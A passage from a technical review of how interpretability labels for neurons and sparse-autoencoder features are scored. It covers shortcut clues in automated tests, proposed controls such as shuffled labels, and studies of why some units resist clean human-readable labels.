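Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code and infer which version the website used. If the marks in non-activating excerpts instead fell at random, the centre would get a mark about a fifth of the time and the rule would score 0.880. It would then beat the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scores 0.969. Non-activating excerpts have 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones have 1.9.

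The judges showed little sign of using the position of the marks. Chen looked at excerpts from 50 features, choosing 16 excerpts for each of three judges on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven of the 16 activated the feature without a mark in the centre, and the judges accepted nine or ten of these. They rejected all five non-activating excerpts with a mark in the centre. The sample is very small, but a judge that never learns the right answers would have no obvious way to discover the rule. It is less clear whether the judges used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better, but this could also happen if both do well on features with sharply defined activations.

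Models trained on such data are at greater risk of relying on the position clue. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from labels, using Neuronpedia's centred excerpts, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same kind of model trained without labels scored 0.438, so most of the performance didn't require a label. The first model's score fell to 0.193 on text without the position clue. Developers of fine-tuned simulators, such as the one Choi and colleagues built, need to check whether their models rely on this clue.

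EleutherAI's current software removes one clue by no longer centring excerpts by default, but it introduces another by always marking the same position in non-activating excerpts. Classifying an excerpt as non-activating whenever that position is marked scores 0.978. Chen also found that the explainer's input for writing each label included 10 of that feature's 50 test excerpts.

### Excerpts and tokens in simulation scores

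Simulation has a related weakness when the test mixes top examples with random text. Chen took 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, which lists each neuron's five top excerpts first. A rule that predicts an activation of 1 for every token in those five and 0 for everything else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. Predictions can therefore score higher than GPT-4's without distinguishing between tokens in the same excerpt. This is not evidence that GPT-4 cheated, because it could not see the order of the excerpts and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data.

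The simulation score can be split into a part for whole excerpts and a part for the tokens within them:

r = r_b η η̂ + r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²)

Here η² is the share of the variation in real activations that comes from differences between the excerpts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations. r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted averages, and r_w is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average. A simulator that gives every token in an excerpt the same value has η̂ = 1, so the r_w term disappears and its score can't exceed η. On OpenAI's data, η averaged 0.288, so a simulator that can't distinguish tokens within an excerpt could in principle have scored well above GPT-4.

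### Controls

Chen proposes two controls. In the first, the judge gets each feature's test with another feature's label. If the score stays high with these shuffled labels, the judge isn't using the label. In the second, researchers report the best score that any simple rule can achieve without a label. A judge's score counts as evidence about the label only if it is higher than that best score and drops to the same level or below when the labels are shuffled.

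Better test data can also make the rules useless. Chen cut 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. The best rule that used one position for all features then scored only 0.015. The language model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using their content. For fuzzing, one could mark each non-activating excerpt at the same positions as a randomly chosen activating excerpt, though Chen hasn't tested this.

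Jev, a commercial model, had the best result on the web text, scoring 0.331 with real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Much of the paper presents Jev's results, including a comparison in which it beats GPT-4's 2023 predictions. But Jev had no advantage over GPT-4 by rank correlation, and its developer doesn't disclose its training data, which may include OpenAI's public release. Chen reports no funding from or affiliation with the developer and says the paper isn't recommending Jev. Llama's results also support the case for the controls, so that case doesn't depend on Jev.

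Clues in the test data seem to inflate scores more than they change how features rank. Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and 0.331 on the web text, but its rankings of 49 features on the two sets had a correlation of 0.73. The sets also differed in excerpt length and in the mix of activating and random text, so the position clue may not explain the whole drop in score.

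### Features of an untrained network

A label can be accurate, and its score reliable, even if the feature has nothing to do with what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on copies with random parameters, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, features from the trained and random models got similar automated scores, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations about equally well.

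This result is compatible with the finding that an untrained SAE did much worse than a trained one on fuzzing and detection. That experiment randomized the SAE and kept the trained language model, whereas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomized language model. A random network still processes different words differently, so an SAE trained on its activations can probably find a feature that is active only on the word "stop". The label "the word 'stop'" would then be correct, and its high score would be justified.

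A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same tests on a randomized model and measuring how abstract the features are. For example, a feature that responds to a single word is much less informative about a model's training than one that responds to sarcasm, even if both labels score 0.9.

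### Wrong labels with high scores

Huang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring labels from OpenAI's 2023 study were accurate. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fit the label.

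Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. Pairing labels with random neurons gave an F1 of 0, so the labels did carry information.

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of only −0.1 with the simulation score, which suggests that a label scoring 0.95 is no more trustworthy than one scoring 0.8. The correlation is weak partly because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so it doesn't show that simulation scores are useless for telling good labels from bad ones.

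Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. Supporters of simulation could call this a harder standard than the one Bills and colleagues claimed to meet, which was only that a score above 0.8 means the label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. The lower threshold could explain some of the missing recall, but not the low precision, because it makes a neuron more likely to count as active on "Thursday".

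Vague labels make precision hard to measure. Over 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", and it's unclear whether this label predicts an activation on "lasagne". Another common form is a broad category followed by a narrow one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. The researchers removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so the 0.64 applies to the clearer cases. They suggest that a programming language might suit such labels better than English.

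They also tested whether neurons with a given label affect how the model uses the concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They would record a neuron's activation while the model processed "The year after 2000 is", then insert that value while it processed the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year for this task, the answer should change to "2001". The success rate is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

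The main tests covered labels about numbers, verbs, places and times, and swapped many neurons at once. The tasks included converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities. Neurons chosen by their labels and simulation scores did about as well as randomly chosen neurons, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences did much better than either group. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect.

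That last group had an advantage because the researchers chose its neurons using the same sentences they tested them on. But its success shows that some neurons had a strong combined effect, and that the labels were a poor guide to finding them. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer, so a failed swap may mean only that the concept is spread over hundreds of neurons.

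The result seems to conflict with the ablation scores in OpenAI's study, which broadly agreed with the simulation scores. But an ablation score is based on the ratio of two changes in the model's output, so it can be high even if both changes are tiny and the neuron hardly matters.

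## Units that resist a clean label

In published tests, the share of units whose labels fail ranges from about one in seven to nearly all. These rates don't measure how many units are impossible to understand, because wrong labels can get high scores and coherent units can get low ones.

| Units | What counts as passing | Score from guessing | Share that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56 SAE features, SmolLM2 135M | Researchers find the odd one out at least 30% of the time | 20% | 14% |
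| 256 channels, conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet | One group of people writes a phrase and another accepts it | Not measured | 24% |
| 96 channels, conv1 of the same network | Same | Not measured | 41% |
| 500 neurons labelled by CLIP-Dissect | The label is a good match | Not measured | 34.5% |
| 141 SAE features, protein model | Claude finds the odd one out significantly more often than chance | 20% | 57% |
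| The same 141 features | Claude finds the odd one out at least half the time | 20% | 88% |
| 307,200 neurons, GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's label gets a simulation score of at least 0.8 | 0 | 99.7% |

The protein model's figures of 57% and 88% differ only because they use different pass marks. A simulation score of 0.8 is a much stricter pass mark, because the label must account for 64% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The rows also mix neurons with SAE features and images with text, so an average of the last column would be meaningless.

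A unit may end up without a clean label for four main reasons. The unit may be a mixture of things that the network represents separately, the label may be too simple, the labelling may have gone wrong, or the unit may respond to something people have no concept of. More than one reason can apply to the same unit.

### The wrong unit

If superposition is common, many neurons are coordinates that several directions share, and there is no reason to expect such a neuron to have its own label. People should then find it easier to recognize what activates a well-chosen direction than what activates a single neuron in the same layer.

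Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this prediction on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They found directions with non-negative matrix factorization, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a table of activations, A, as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each column of D is a direction, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each input. No entry in Z or D can be negative, so directions can add to each other but never cancel out.

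The researchers paired each of 80 neurons per network with a direction. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, recorded the activations of its whole layer on those images, and learned ten directions from them. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the images. Participants then did the usual forced-choice task with either neurons or directions. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 passed the checks.

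In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer by elimination. To make this harder in the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrast images from the same ImageNet categories as the top images, or from broader categories where necessary. If the top images showed dogs, the contrast images would ideally show dogs too.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
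| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, least activating images as contrast | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions scored higher than neurons in every comparison, and on ResNet50 the matched images nearly doubled the gap. In that experiment, people made over a third fewer errors with directions than with neurons. Scores for directions also rose with depth in both networks, while scores for neurons showed no clear trend. The directions also seem to play a real part in classification. The researchers estimated how sensitive the classification was to each one, and directions were as important as the neurons they were paired with in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16.

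People found the two networks' neurons equally interpretable, but they found ResNet50's directions more interpretable than the other network's. ResNet50's directions were also spread over more neurons on average, as one would expect if it relied more on superposition.

However, the procedure favors directions over neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and cars, and dogs are more common among its top 300 images. Its partner direction may then capture only the dogs, so the test leaves out the cars. People would probably find the main theme of almost any mixed set of images easier to recognize than the whole set. A fairer comparison would include directions found in the same way for random mixtures of neurons, since random mixtures in BERT produced patterns in their top examples as often as neurons did. Colin and colleagues also point out that they didn't test directions learned from a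 layer's activations as a whole, and that their matched images only partly prevented people from answering by elimination.

Choosing the wrong unit probably explains many failures, especially in language models, where SAE features have done far better than neurons. But it can't explain all of them. People still made mistakes on about 15% of trials with ResNet50's directions, and three of the seven rows in the table of failure rates concern SAE features, which researchers designed to solve this problem.

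### Labels with more than one part

A unit might respond to something definite that one word or phrase can't express. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends Network Dissection by combining its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In each round, the search tries adding each remaining concept to the ten best formulas so far, then keeps the ten best results. It scores formulas by IoU, as Network Dissection does.

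"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas of up to ten concepts to label 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average overlap between a unit's activations and its label, measured as intersection over union (IoU), rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-part formula that added pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, and excluded football fields, raised this to 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept available.

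Linear labels go further by giving each concept a weight. The method from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* predicts a unit's activation on an image x as

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c₁|x) is the probability that the image shows concept c₁, estimated from annotations or by SigLIP. The method chooses up to ten concepts and stops early if another one would add too little.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and 40 others show cats. A unit has an activation of 3 on every dog, 2 on every cat and 0 on everything else.

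| Label | IoU | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| dog | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| cat or dog | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 × dog + 2 × cat | | 1.00 |

"Cat or dog" clearly beats either word alone, and adding weights improves it very little. Weights matter more when the activations are further apart. Suppose another unit has an activation of 10 on ten photographs of skiing and 2 on sixty of dogs. The label "skiing" has a correlation of 0.90 with the unit's activations, while "skiing or dog" has only 0.73 because it treats the two as equally strong. "10 × skiing + 2 × dog" is again perfect. Oikarinen and Weng found a similar unit in ResNet-50 that activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dog-like animals. Labels based only on its top examples missed the animals.

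Weaker activations also affect the network's performance. When Oikarinen and Weng switched off ResNet-50's channels one at a time, the 100 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of that channel's total effect on performance. The top 10% of photographs accounted for 31%.

Linear labels had an average correlation of 0.38 with ResNet-50's activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's single words. Some of the gain may come from fitting the whole range of activations rather than from the extra concepts. Even so, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activations.

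These formulas can also improve a score without explaining anything. Allowing more concepts can never lower the best possible IoU, and with enough ORs a formula could list the contents of every image that activates the unit. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ran a similar search on untrained networks and got formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". In a trained ResNet-18, 93% of units had labels of this kind for their weakest activations, where IoU was also highest.

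The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, under the usual restrictions on the formula's form. When annotated concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best available. An odd-looking formula may therefore be due more to the search than to the unit's behavior.

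A formula explains a unit best when its parts share a property that also predicts how the unit responds to things outside the formula. Mu and Andreas described one unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random list. From the images, they concluded that the unit detects vertical rails, which nobody had annotated. If they are right, a picket fence should also activate it. If only cradles, buses and fire escapes do, the formula is just a list, though a list may correctly describe a polysemantic unit.

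Mu and Andreas inspected the strongest activations of 128 units and judged that 69% of the units responded to some meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated things. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as having a single theme only if its labels were related across five ranges of activation, and about 85% of units did not meet this criterion. They warn that such judgments are subjective.

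### Bad labels and arbitrary features

Sometimes a unit follows a simple pattern that the labeller misses. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found several examples among SAE features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One had the machine-written label "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff", so it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop".

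They confirmed this by changing the feature's activation while Llama wrote. Given the start of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the model normally went on to write about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model avoided the word "coffin" but still used "casket". This is much easier to explain if the feature stands for a string of letters than if it stands for coffee.

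Ronge and colleagues argue that such features undermine the claim that SAEs find interpretable features, because the aim was to find human concepts rather than strings of letters. That seems too harsh, since "words containing 'coff'" is an understandable label and it was the labelling model that failed in this case. The example is a reason not to trust the model's label or assume that every feature is abstract.

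Another feature had the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It stayed inactive on "coffee" alone but was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". A feature that the labelling model described as referring to climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens, so no short phrase about a topic could fit it.

Features also don't always differ in the ways their labels suggest. One layer had five features whose labels mentioned coffee. Ronge and colleagues picked ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "cold brew" for the one about drinks. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own words, but only two were, based on normalized totals. The researchers chose these cases by hand to show that failures are easy to find, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

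Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to sort failures by cause. They built a system that shows a person 20 texts that activate an SAE feature, labels from three language models, and scores for each label. Three experts used it to examine features from Gemma 2 9B. They first compared similar features in pairs, then judged whether the labels fitted, and finally looked for the reason if they didn't. These are their verdicts on the features they judged by hand:

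| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The labels fit | 41 | 40 | 61 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| The labels miss a pattern in spelling or word form | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| The labels miss a topic or context | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The feature has no coherent pattern | 16 | 20 | 25 |

Comparing features in pairs exposed problems that nobody would notice by looking at one feature at a time. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The label for "state" was accurate. The problem was how the two features divided the words, since there is no obvious reason for one to cover every "sta" word except "state".

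A classifier then extended each expert's verdicts to all 16,384 features. It classified 43% to 46% of them as having no coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% as failures of the label. Kim and colleagues conclude that the SAE causes most failures, so better prompts for the labelling models would fix few of them.

These percentages are shaky. The researchers checked the verdicts against 233 features that one of them had judged with help from a language model. On F1 averaged equally over the five categories, the experts' own verdicts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Like the classifier, every expert found more incoherent features than poor labels. However, the system deliberately steered experts towards some kinds of feature, including ambiguous ones, so their counts aren't estimates for the whole SAE.

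"No coherent pattern" also means only that an expert saw none, usually after about a minute. One expert first rejected the label "missing" for a feature because few of the texts seemed to fit, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Kim and colleagues worry that seeing the label first had biased this expert. That is possible, but a reader can also overlook a real pattern that is expressed in different words.

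Automated scores don't solve this problem. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed cut-offs on the scores and on the similarity between features, 58% of the reference-set features that had no coherent pattern were classified as well explained.

### Properties that people don't use

Even a perfect labeller would fail if a unit responded to something for which people have no concept. Freiesleben argues that networks probably learn many such properties. He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. A network trained to tell sweaters from shoes doesn't have to rely on human concepts. It could use shoelaces, as people might, but also a texture typical of sweaters or a background colour that happens to be common in the training photographs.

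Developers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks. This works well, so the network must have learned properties that are useful beyond its original data, not just background colours and other accidents. Some of these properties are human concepts, such as the colour red, which researchers have found image classifiers rely on to recognize fire engines.

Adversarial examples suggest that some of what networks learn doesn't match human concepts. These are inputs with small changes that cause large mistakes, such as a photo of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. Freiesleben cites research by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that networks use patterns that people don't, and that these patterns reliably predict the right answer in ordinary images. He speculates that there are many more useful properties of this kind than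 human concepts.

This is a good argument that networks use such properties, but it doesn't show that any particular unit responds to one. Freiesleben himself doubts that networks keep even human concepts in single units. An unfamiliar property could be spread over thousands of neurons, and a neuron that someone failed to label might instead respond to both cats and cars.

Stronger models may be harder to understand because they have moved further from human concepts. Colin and colleagues raise this possibility in their study of six vision transformers, suggesting that the generality of foundation models may make their features less interpretable. They describe many of these features as diffuse, mixing an object with the surrounding scene, and people did worse on models with less concentrated features. But a diffuse feature can still be close to human concepts. For example, "a boat and the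 harbour around it" is easy to understand, even if it's hard to know where to click.

Ronge and colleagues mention a review that also warns that features may become less interpretable as models grow. They contrast this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that AI systems and people tend to arrive at similar concepts because both learn about the same world. The evidence so far is inconclusive, since some comparisons of image models find that more accurate ones are harder to interpret and others don't.

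Mu and Andreas found that units with better-fitting formulas in their scene network tended to be active when the network was more accurate (a correlation of 0.31). In a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The easily described units in that network often responded to crude cues, such as the word "man" appearing in the first sentence but not the second. So some units may be easy to label because the network relies on a shortcut. However, the formulas could use only individual words, parts of speech and the overlap between sentences, so a unit that responded to sarcasm would have looked hard to describe.

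### Telling the explanations apart

A neuron may resist a clean label because it is a mixture or because the label is too simple. If it is a mixture, researchers should be able to rebuild its activations from a few directions that people can predict on new inputs, and changing those directions should affect the network's output. If only the label is too simple, a longer label should correctly predict when the same neuron responds, including on new images and for related things the label doesn't list.

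If the labelling failed, people should be able to predict from examples when the unit activates, even though its label scores badly, or another attempt should produce a much better label, as happened with the Llama neuron whose five labels scored between 0.01 and 0.86. An arbitrary split needs a different test, because each half may have an accurate label. Combining the two features should give a simpler rule than either has alone, as with "state" and the other "sta" words. The boundary between them may also move if researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

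It is hardest to establish that a unit responds to a property people don't use, because such a unit looks like noise. It should follow a stable rule even though people can't predict its activations. For example, a separately trained network might have a unit with nearly the same activations on new inputs, which would be very unlikely if the activations were random. Researchers would also need to show that the unit affects the output and that no similar unit appears in an untrained network. If people still couldn't predict the unit's activations after long practice with feedback, that would be fairly strong evidence that it responds to something they can't easily learn to recognize. None of the studies described here has taken a single unit through all these steps.

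A failed label is much weaker evidence. It rules out only one description, written by one person or model from a limited set of examples, and it may not even do that if the judge made a mistake. The right word may also not exist yet. Freiesleben points out that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. Nobody in 1926 could have named a smartphone detector, but people could still have learned from a few pictures to pick out the phones.
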